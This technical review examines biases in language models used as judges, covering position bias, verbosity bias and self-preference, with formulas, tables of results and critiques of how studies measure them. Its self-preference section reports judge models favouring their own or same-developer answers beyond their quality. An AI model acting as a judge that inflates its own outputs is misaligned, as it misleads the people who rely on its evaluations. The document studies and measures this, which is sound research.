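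Identical answers are also a poor substitute for equally good ones in tests of position bias. All three judges declared a tie on every pair of identical, non-blank texts, including Llama, which followed position on 58 of the 60 reworded pairs. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, measured position bias on identical answers, found a lean of at most 0.04 in five models, and concluded that the bias had become negligible. The Llama result shows that this doesn't follow, because a judge can recognize a copy and still choose by position when two different answers seem equally good.

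### Position bias and accuracy across 21 judges

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on a much larger scale. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges over 118 runs. One set of runs compared verdicts with benchmark labels, and another repeated each item three to five times. A third showed the 2,391 MT-Bench pairs in both orders to measure bias. They switched off or limited reasoning in models that could reason before answering, so the results may not hold for judges with full reasoning.

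Net bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. It was also one of the five models that Soumik tested on identical answers.

The bias figures need some caution because nine of the 17 judges with both figures have a net bias above half their flip rate, which is impossible for a judge that must pick a winner. Qwen 3 8B, for example, has a flip rate of 0.189 and a bias of 0.192. Ties are a likely cause, since MT-Bench allows them. If P(first wins) counts ties in its denominator, a judge with no lean that ties on 10% of verdicts picks each slot in 45% of all verdicts, and its apparent bias is 0.05. Ties can also hide a lean, because a judge that picks the first slot in 50% of verdicts, the second in 40% and neither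 in 10% would score 0. A safer formula is half the difference between the two slots' shares of verdicts, which equals net bias when there are no ties and doesn't count ties as a lean toward either slot.

Even a correctly measured net bias says little about accuracy, as a comparison with kappa shows.

| Judge | Net bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Kappa (MT-Bench) | Kappa (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
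| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.376 | 0.372 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.430 | 0.715 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.486 | 0.545 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.437 | 0.578 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.406 | 0.289 |

Of the 21 judges, GPT-5.4-mini has one of the lowest net biases and the lowest MT-Bench kappa. DeepSeek V3.2 has about seven times the bias but the third-highest kappa. A developer choosing between them on net bias alone would pick GPT-5.4-mini, which agrees less with people on MT-Bench and with the correct answers on JudgeBench.

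The flip rate is more informative than the net bias. Among the 17 judges with both figures, the rank correlation with high MT-Bench kappa is only about 0.1 for low net bias but about 0.8 for a low flip rate. This is partly because flips in opposite directions cancel in the net bias, even though each flip on a pair with a true winner includes one wrong verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found a stronger correlation, −0.957, between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks more appealing. The flip rate there was 32.0% for the smallest judge and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the four MiniMax models.

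These correlations describe particular groups of judges, and the researchers needed labels to find them. They can't be used to calculate a judge's accuracy from its flip rate. On MT-Bench, for example, Minimax M2.7 flipped more often than GPT-5.4-mini but had the higher kappa. Flip rates also depend on the items. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 flipped less often on JudgeBench (2.2%) than on MT-Bench (3.8%).

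### Averaging over both orders

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the verdicts, so that an answer that wins once and loses once gets half a win. This removes any advantage that a system gained from always appearing in the same slot. Under the model above, an answer that looks better than its rival by d wins an average share of

½ [σ(d + κ) + σ(d − κ)]

This is exactly one half when d is 0 and above one half when d is positive, so averaging keeps the right sign, at least for apparent quality.

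Averaging over both orders doesn't restore the information that the bias destroyed. If d is 1, an unbiased judge gives the better-looking answer 73% of the wins. If κ is 3, that answer wins 98% of the time from the first slot and 12% from the second, for an average of 55%. Its margin above 50% has shrunk from 23 points to 5, which a small test could easily miss. The cancellation also assumes that κ is the same for both answers. If long answers gain more from coming first than short ones do, some of the bias remains after averaging.

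Some developers keep a verdict only if the judge gives it in both answer orders, and otherwise record a tie. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench by 4.7 percentage points, although the gain was not significant after a correction for 20 comparisons. Human labels on MT-Bench include ties, so a judge can raise its agreement by declaring more of them. On LLMBar every pair has a better answer, and Soumik's scoring counts a tie as a mistake. The rule can only lower the score there, apart from random variation, because it turns some correct verdicts into ties and never corrects a wrong one.

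Letting the judge declare a tie has mixed effects. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their basic prompt, the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its conflicts rose from 53% to 70%. The option worked better when judges wrote an assessment of each summary and then scored four criteria separately. Together the two changes cut conflicts by 44% to 65%. But the judges then tied in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. A judge that always declared a tie would never flip, so a flip rate needs to be read alongside the share of pairs that get a winner.

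Averaging does not correct errors that are independent of order. In the example of 100 pairs, it turns the 20 flipped pairs into ties. If the judge is wrong on 15 of the 80 pairs where its verdict held, those 15 errors remain. They may also look more trustworthy because the two verdicts match.

Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries in which the judge had picked a consistent winner for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle of preferences. But a judge that ranked summaries purely by length would produce no cycles either, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that the judge agrees with people. *DIAL* (2026) therefore estimates the effect of order separately, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to relate the corrected verdicts to what people prefer.

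## Verbosity bias

A judge has a verbosity bias if it favors longer answers more than their quality warrants. The term covers three preferences. Suppose an answer reads "Yeast gives off gas, which makes dough rise." A judge that prefers length would favor any longer answer, whatever the extra words contained. A judge that prefers padding would favor a version that made the same point twice. A judge that prefers elaboration would favor a version that added "a process long recognized as fundamental to successful baking", which sounds substantial but adds no information about dough.

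A test for one form of verbosity bias can miss another. When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, it chose the more elaborate version every time, but it penalized obvious filler. It might therefore have passed the 2023 padding test, which repeated the items of a list.

A judge can also notice length without preferring it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three judge models rate how verbose the answers of 25 language models were. Across models, the judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. These correlations don't measure which answers the judges preferred. Much of the gap may be noise, because the human ratings were few and had a reliability of only 0.31. The usual correction for low reliability would raise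 0.44 to about 0.79.

### Why a preference for longer answers proves no bias

Longer answers are often better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used a model to write answers at different levels of quality. Always picking the longer answer would have identified the better one in 99.3% of the comparisons, while the human judges identified it in 66.9%. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that longer chatbot answers win mainly because they carry more information.

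Strong associations between length and verdicts are hard to interpret. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), model judges ranked answers to medical questions. For the same question and judge, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote it and where it appeared. The longer answers may have been padded, or they may have covered more symptoms and warnings.

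Zarei and colleagues tried to control for length. In the first drafts of their news summaries, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner. They then made the models redraft until nearly every summary was within 10% of a target length, and the share fell to 57%. This 17-point drop doesn't measure bias, though, because a longer draft may include an extra finding from the article, and shortening the draft may remove it.

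The share of pairs in which a judge prefers the longer answer can misrepresent its length bias. On Neighbor, a subset of LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, but the longer answer was better in only 13% according to human labels, so the judge favored length far too often. On Natural, another subset, the judge preferred the longer answer in 55% of pairs, close to the 56% in the human labels. Without the labels, the raw shares would wrongly suggest that the judge was more biased toward long answers on Natural than on Neighbor.

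*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, uses human preferences as the baseline for this reason. GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than the human annotators did, and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B favored them 1.9 points less. When the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

### Why comparisons cannot separate length from quality

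Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons solves this problem. Their full model adds a term for length to the one that isolates position bias. When answer i appears first and answer j second,

P(i wins) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ)

Here θᵢ is the true quality of answer i and may take any value. The covariate xᵢ is a fixed feature of the answer, such as its length or an indicator that is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one. The coefficient c is the judge's preference for that feature, so measuring verbosity bias requires estimating c. As before, κ is the bonus for coming first.

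Take any number δ, replace every θᵢ by θᵢ + δxᵢ, and replace c by c − δ. The log-odds that i wins become

(θᵢ + δxᵢ) − (θⱼ + δxⱼ) + (c − δ)(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

= θᵢ − θⱼ + δ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) − δ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

= θᵢ − θⱼ + c(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ

The two terms in δ cancel and leave the original expression. This holds for every pair of answers, in either order, so every comparison has the same probability as before. Since δ can be any number, the verdicts are equally consistent with every value of c. They identify only the apparent quality of each answer, θᵢ + cxᵢ, up to a constant shared by all answers.

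Two answers are enough to see the problem. Suppose one is terse (x = 0), the other is elaborated (x = 1), and κ is 0.5. Three quite different explanations predict exactly the same verdicts:

| Explanation | θ of terse answer | θ of elaborated answer | c | Elaborated answer wins when first | Elaborated answer wins when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal answers, biased judge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 82% | 62% |
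| Elaborated answer better, unbiased judge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 82% | 62% |
| Elaborated answer worse, very biased judge | 0 | −1 | 2 | 82% | 62% |

Setting δ to 1 turns the first row into the second, and setting it to −1 turns the first row into the third.

Judging each pair in both orders can isolate the position term because that term stays with the slot when the answers are swapped. An answer's length moves with the answer, so swapping does not help isolate c.

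Xu and colleagues point out that the mathematics is familiar from psychological testing. Their complaint is that people who "debias" judges present c as a measurement. Software will return a value for c if the analyst supplies a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing the data. With a weak prior on c, the estimate is close to

ĉ = Cov(φ, x) / Var(x)

where φ is apparent quality. This is the slope of apparent quality on length, so the method counts the whole association between the two as bias. In the example it would choose the first row of the table, but only because it assumes that true quality is unrelated to length.

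### The assumption behind length-controlled win rates

A widely used correction makes a different assumption. AlpacaEval compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model the judge's log-odds of preferring the chatbot m to the baseline b as

(q_m − q_b) + w·tanh(Δ/s) + (h_m − h_b)·g

The first term is the overall difference in quality between the models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and w is the weight on length. Because tanh levels off, very large differences count for little more than large ones. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate that the fitted model predicts when the length term is set to zero.

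This model has one quality score per chatbot instead of one per answer. A chatbot's answers vary in length, so the data can determine w, and Xu and colleagues' proof does not apply. This requires assuming that, after the adjustment for difficulty, a chatbot's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

The correction makes the benchmark harder to game. A GPT-4 model's ordinary win rate was 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones, but its length-controlled win rate only rose from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's correlation with the rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is the best evidence that the corrected ranking is closer to what people prefer, and it relies on human votes.

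The method also requires each chatbot to give some answers shorter than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this objection about a model whose training had lengthened its answers by 1,883 characters on average. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the data don't show how it performs at equal length, and the corrected win rate is an extrapolation.

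### Showing the same content at two lengths

Xu and colleagues addressed the problem by changing the comparisons. They wrote 12 true and 12 false statements about the Moon and combined them into answers of six statements each. Each answer had a terse version, which listed the statements, and an elaborated version, which added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each one.

If the two versions have the same quality, θ cancels when a judge compares them. The log-odds that the first answer wins are c + κ when the elaborated version comes first and −c + κ when the terse version does, so the two orders determine both c and κ. The substitution from the proof no longer works, because it would have to add δ to the quality of the elaborated version only, and the two qualities would then differ unless δ were 0.

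To measure how much the verdicts reveal about c, Xu and colleagues tried values from 1 below their estimate to 1 above it. For each value, they chose the other quantities to fit the verdicts as well as possible and calculated the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed verdicts. The difference in log-likelihood between the best and worst fits is in nats. A difference of 1 nat means that the verdicts are about 2.7 times as probable under the best-fitting value as under the worst, and a difference of 0 means that they are equally probable under both.

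They did this with four open-weight judges on 48 pools of answers, which came in four sizes, and analyzed the same verdicts in two ways.

| Sets of statements in the pool | Evidence about c if each version has its own quality | Evidence about c if both versions share one quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

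With separate qualities, the evidence was zero in all 48 pools, although the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. With shared qualities, the best value of c made the verdicts in the largest pools about 10⁷⁵ times as probable as the worst value did. This ratio measures how precisely the data determine c, not how large the bias was.

Since the verdicts were identical in both analyses, all of this evidence depends on the premise that the two versions are equally good.

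### Differences between judges and model families

For their main comparison of 15 judges, Xu and colleagues built pools of 30 answers. They assigned elaboration almost independently of the number of true statements, so the assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration held by design. Exactly five answers in each pool contained no false statements. The table shows the share of those five that appeared in each judge's top five, before and after correcting for elaboration and position.

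| Judge | Pools | Estimated c | Top five found | Top five found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | +1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
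| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 1 | +0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

With no position effect, a c of 1 means a judge prefers an elaborated answer to an equally accurate terse one about 73% of the time. The five judges with the largest positive values of c gained between 0.20 and 0.32 from the correction. A majority vote over both orders did not help these judges, because swapping the order does not change which answer is elaborated.

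The strongest models found all five correct answers without help, but they may still be biased. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a c of +0.46, but it could tell true statements from false ones well enough that elaboration never changed the top five. The samples are small, with a single pool for two of the judges, and only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant. The estimates are also rough, since Xu and colleagues give Llama's c on the Moon answers as +0.99 elsewhere in the paper.

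Soumik used another set of pairs and found differences between model families. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers and then expanded them from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would score +1.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning |
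|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

With 50 pairs, these scores have a standard error of up to 0.14, so the basic prompt gives no clear evidence that Claude prefers concise answers. GPT-4o's apparent neutrality also disappeared when the prompt changed. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, but they don't test whether a judge prefers expanded text.

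As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. With the basic prompt, the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o don't simply favor short answers. The control can't rule out a length bias in the other three judges, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score.

A model's family is a poor predictor of its verbosity bias. In Xu and colleagues' results, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are biased in opposite directions, and the c of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite is six times that of Gemini-2.5-pro.

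### When a length correction helps

Correcting for length improves a ranking when length is a poor guide to quality. On LLMBar's Neighbor subset, Xu and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with differences in length and formatting, which raised agreement with the human labels from 0.58 to 0.86. On the Manual subset, agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.80. On Natural, where the judge's preference for length already matched the labels, it fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.93.

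This correction was fitted with the human labels, so it does not show that a correction would work without them. The gain on Neighbor is also less impressive than it looks, because the longer answer was better in only 13% of those pairs, and a rule that always picked the shorter answer would score about 0.87. The correction may have learned little more than how the benchmark's designers chose their pairs.

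The same kind of correction does harm when longer answers are better. On SummEval, where the reference was human ratings, correcting for length without labels lowered the share of the best summaries the method identified, from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the corresponding share fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because its reference rankings came from GPT-4, which may itself favor detail.

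In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and it did harm once the correlation passed a threshold. That threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers. A tester without labels knows neither the correlation nor the threshold, so Xu and colleagues use a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction.

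### Near-zero correlations and a 100% preference

Norman and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion than Xu and colleagues. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. On MT-Bench, the correlations for their 21 judges ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103. They recommend that developers stop treating verbosity as a leading concern under standard pairwise rubrics, though they tested only one rubric and warn against generalizing from it. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that chose the elaborated answer every time in Xu and colleagues' test, had the highest correlation.

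Differences in the test material could explain part of the contrast. Xu and colleagues' pairs had the same content, and the judge had to pick a winner, so even a slight preference for elaboration could decide every pair. MT-Bench answers usually differ in quality, and people called a tie on only 24% of the comparisons in Soumik's sample. The 100% figure therefore shows that GPT-4o-mini's preference is consistent, but not how large a quality difference it can outweigh. In the pools of 30 answers, where equally accurate answers often contained different statements, the estimates for GPT-4o-mini imply that it would choose the elaborated one only about 70% of the time.

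The measures also differ. Norman and colleagues measured length, while Xu and colleagues varied elaboration. If a judge rewards elaboration and penalizes filler, the two effects can offset each other in a correlation with length. The correlation also reflects any link between length and quality, so it could hide a bias toward long answers if the longer answers in the set were slightly worse.

*MeditronFO* (2026), a study of models for clinical use, shows that the correlation between length and judges' preferences depends heavily on the answers being compared. When two models wrote answers of similar length, two judges' preferences correlated with relative length at 0.13 and 0.14. For another model, which wrote more than its rival on 99% of questions, the correlation was −0.14. But 58 of that model's answers were cut off at the length limit, so a judge would have had good reason to mark down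 some of the longest.

Longer answers can also win most of the time even when length correlates only weakly with the verdict. In Zarei and colleagues' first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, yet the correlation between the length difference and the verdict was only about 0.25. A verdict has just two values, while length differences vary widely, so even a judge that always picked the longer answer would usually have a correlation below 1.

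None of this fully explains why the correlations in Norman and colleagues' results are so low. Zarei and colleagues still found a correlation of about 0.16 after equalizing the lengths of their summaries. Even if verdicts were unrelated to length, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 pairs, yet all 21 judges had correlations about half that size or smaller. Their results are not independent, because they judged the same pairs and often agreed, but such uniformly tiny values are still surprising.

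A coding error could produce this pattern. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and compares a 300-word answer with a 100-word one in both orders. The length difference, first minus second, is +200 in one order and −200 in the other. If the verdict is coded by slot, it also changes sign and the correlation is 1, but if it is coded by answer, it stays the same in both orders and the correlation is 0. The individual verdicts that Norman and colleagues plan to release would show whether they made this error. Soumik made a related mistake in an earlier analysis, treating slot as length. After the correction, three of the five judges preferred longer answers, whereas all five had appeared to prefer concise ones.

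Without further checks, the near-zero correlations are weak evidence that verbosity bias has gone away. They also rank judges differently from a direct test on Soumik's pairs. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest correlations, at 0.0011, but the strongest preference for the longer answer in that test.

### Whether readers value the elaboration

The paired test has its own blind spot. Suppose the extra clauses change an answer's value to its readers by v, which may be positive or negative. The elaborated version then has quality θ + v, and its advantage over the terse version, averaged over both orders, is

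v + c

The test identifies this sum, which equals the judge's bias only if v is 0. The test overstates the bias if readers like the elaboration and understates it if they find it tedious.

It is reasonable to assume that v is 0 for the Moon answers, because Xu and colleagues asked the judge "Which answer is more accurate and complete?", and a clause without content does not make an answer more accurate or complete. If the judge were asked which answer is more helpful, the same clause might matter, since it could make a list of bare facts easier to read.

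It is also hard to lengthen a text without changing how useful it is. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o makes the wrong answer in each JudgeBench pair about 50% longer. The prompt forbids new facts but allows more examples that restate existing points, and an example can help a reader without adding a new claim. Because the other answer is known to be correct, a judge that switches to the expanded one has still made a mistake. On open-ended questions, which have no answer key, the same switch might be justified.

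Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took more care over the rewriting. A language model lengthened each answer and then shortened the result, so that both versions in the final pair had been through the same process. But in their example of verbosity, the long version adds information. The short version says that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and a judge could reasonably prefer it for that advice.

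They also collected three human votes on each of 100 of these pairs and calculated two figures. Skew is the share of pairs on which the model prefers the longer version, and it needs no human votes. Miscalibration is the share on which the model disagrees with the human majority. Across seven models, three of them general-purpose judges, the skew was 60.1%.

Skew alone doesn't show how often a judge disagrees with readers. If a judge and a panel of readers each prefer the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, they may agree on every pair or disagree on as many as 80. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the three general-purpose judges departed most from human preferences on two features, length and vagueness.

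Human votes don't automatically separate length from substance either. *JudgmentBench* rewrote some answers so that the weaker answer in a pair became the longer one, then had the same annotators judge the pairs again. It still could not isolate a length bias, because the longer versions might contain more useful analysis and the rewriting might have changed their quality in other ways.

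## Self-preference

A judge has a self-preference if it favors its own answers more than their quality warrants. The simplest probe has a model compare its own answers with another model's and counts how often it picks its own. This win rate doesn't measure bias, because a judge should pick its own answers when they are better.

Suppose a model and a rival answer the same 100 questions, and the model then acts as judge and picks its own answer 70 times. Four quite different judges would produce this result:

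| Judge | Own answer really better | Picked its own, rightly | Picked its own, wrongly | Picked the rival's, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Favors itself | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Disfavors itself | 80 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Errs equally often both ways | 70 | 55 | 15 | 15 |

Showing each pair in both orders doesn't help measure self-preference. Authorship is a fixed feature of an answer, like length, so Xu and colleagues' proof applies here too, and the judge's own comparisons are consistent with any amount of self-preference. The tester needs other evidence of how good the answers are.

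### Human votes as the standard

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took that evidence from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. They defined the bias as

P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the rival's answer | people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs (0.945) where they preferred its answer, but on only 118 of the 278 (0.425) where they preferred the other answer. The difference of 0.520 was the largest among the eight models tested, all of which are now obsolete.

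The bias looks much smaller if the same counts are used to compare win rates. GPT-4 picked its own answer on 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs and people picked it on 1,960, so GPT-4 gave itself a win rate only 2.3 percentage points higher than people did.

Errors in the human votes could also produce a figure as large as 0.520, because when one model usually wins, many of its recorded losses are really wins that people mislabeled. Suppose a model's answer is better on 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people vote wrongly on 10% of pairs. That is about the error rate implied by the 81% agreement between experts on MT-Bench, if their errors are independent. People would then prefer the rival on 140 pairs, wrongly on 95 of them. A perfect judge would agree with people on 45 of those 140 pairs (0.32) and on 855 of the other 860 (0.99), so it would appear to have a bias of 0.67.

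Wataoka and colleagues also suggest that self-preference may be a side effect of favoring familiar text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually low for text the model wrote itself. Most of the judges they could test favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, and the difference was about the same whether or not the judge had written the answer. If this explanation is right, a judge could also favor answers from closely related models.

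### A panel of other models as the standard

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human votes with a majority vote of three models. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins and the panel gave it 54.5%, a difference of −2.2 points, so by this measure it did not favor its own answers.

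The panel's errors limit how small a bias this method can detect. In a check on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the panel agreed with human annotators on 74. It gave the larger model 66% of the wins, while people gave it 63%. A measured bias of two or three points, such as the 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B, is therefore weak evidence of self-preference.

A large score can be misleading too. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, gave itself a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel did. But a judge that picked winners at random would give itself half the wins, so if the panel gave it only 8%, it would score 42 points without favoring itself.

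*The Judge Is Not Impartial* applies a similar comparison to eight models from 2026. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. The bias is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. A positive figure means the model ranked its own answer closer to the top than the other judges did.

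| Judge | Own answer ranked above a competitor's | Bias in places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 |

All eight judges favored their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Win rates would have been a poor guide to this bias. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them near the top. Sol, by contrast, ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7.

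These figures aren't fully comparable between judges. The other judges ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could have raised them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. Rankings also create some apparent bias, because an answer can only move up if another moves down. If seven judges each raise their own answers by one place and the eighth is fair, the seven lower the eighth's answers by an average of one seventh of a place. The fair judge then appears to have a bias of +0.14, almost half the figure for Qwen 3.8 27B.

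A panel may also include models from the judge's own developer, and each of the eight models here had another model from its developer among the judges. Judges ranked the two answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other developers did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show whether judges favor the other model from their developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this preference separately, using judges that never score their own outputs. A judge can also differ from the panel because the panel is wrong, and the physicians' review of the medical answers was still incomplete.

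*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as free of gold standards, but this method too relies on other models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers from 20 models on a scale of 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. That margin is narrow, since the two scorers differed by 0.54 on average for the same answer.

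Yang and colleagues measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders on these supposedly equal pairs. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when it had written neither. Scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about as many were negative as positive.

The subtraction can't cancel a general preference for a style or length, although they argue that it does. As defined, the baseline includes each pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, meaning it picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that writes and prefers long answers would still get a positive score. Llama-3.2-3B scored almost exactly zero because it was hardly ever consistent, whether or not it had written one of the answers.

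### Comparing a judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers

Questions with an answer key provide a firmer standard than a panel. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) used multiple-choice questions about long texts. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a 73% win rate against other models, but its win rate by the answer key was 66%.

Such a gap combines two kinds of error, which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate. Let a be the share of pairs on which the judge's own answer is better. Let d be the share of those pairs on which the judge votes for itself, and let u be the share of the remaining pairs on which it does so. The votes counted by d are deserved and those counted by u are undeserved. Then

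win rate − a = (1 − a)u − a(1 − d)

For the judge that favors itself in the first table, a is 0.5, u is 0.4 and d is 1, so the gap is 0.20. For the judge that errs equally often in both directions, both terms are 0.15 and the gap is 0, even though the judge denied half of the rival's deserved wins. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on u.

But u isn't a measure of bias either, since a coin toss would make it 0.5. It also covers only questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. A model that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognize the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore added a control:

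1. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's, according to the labels.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer, averaged over both orders.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the same rival, and record the probability of a vote for this substitute. If there are several substitutes, average them.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

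If s is the probability of a vote, the difference for one question is

Δ = s(own answer against rival) − s(substitute against rival)

and the test statistic over N questions is

t = mean(Δ) / √(Var(Δ)/N)

The test is paired because both probabilities come from the same judge and question. A mean clearly above zero shows that the judge favors its own losing answers over other models' losing answers.

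Roytburg and colleagues applied this to 16 models on nine datasets, in 54 combinations. Three of these combinations show how much difference the control makes. The number of votes for the substitute equals the number of undeserved votes minus the excess.

| Judge and dataset | Undeserved votes for itself | Votes for the substitute | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
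| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model with the 41.7-point score, was in effect choosing at random. Qwen2.5-32B cast fewer than half as many undeserved votes for itself, but it did favor its own answers. Chen and colleagues had concluded from the same AlpacaEval answers that larger models are less biased. With the control, the trend across the six Qwen judges is roughly the opposite. The excess is near or below zero for the three smallest and highest for the largest.

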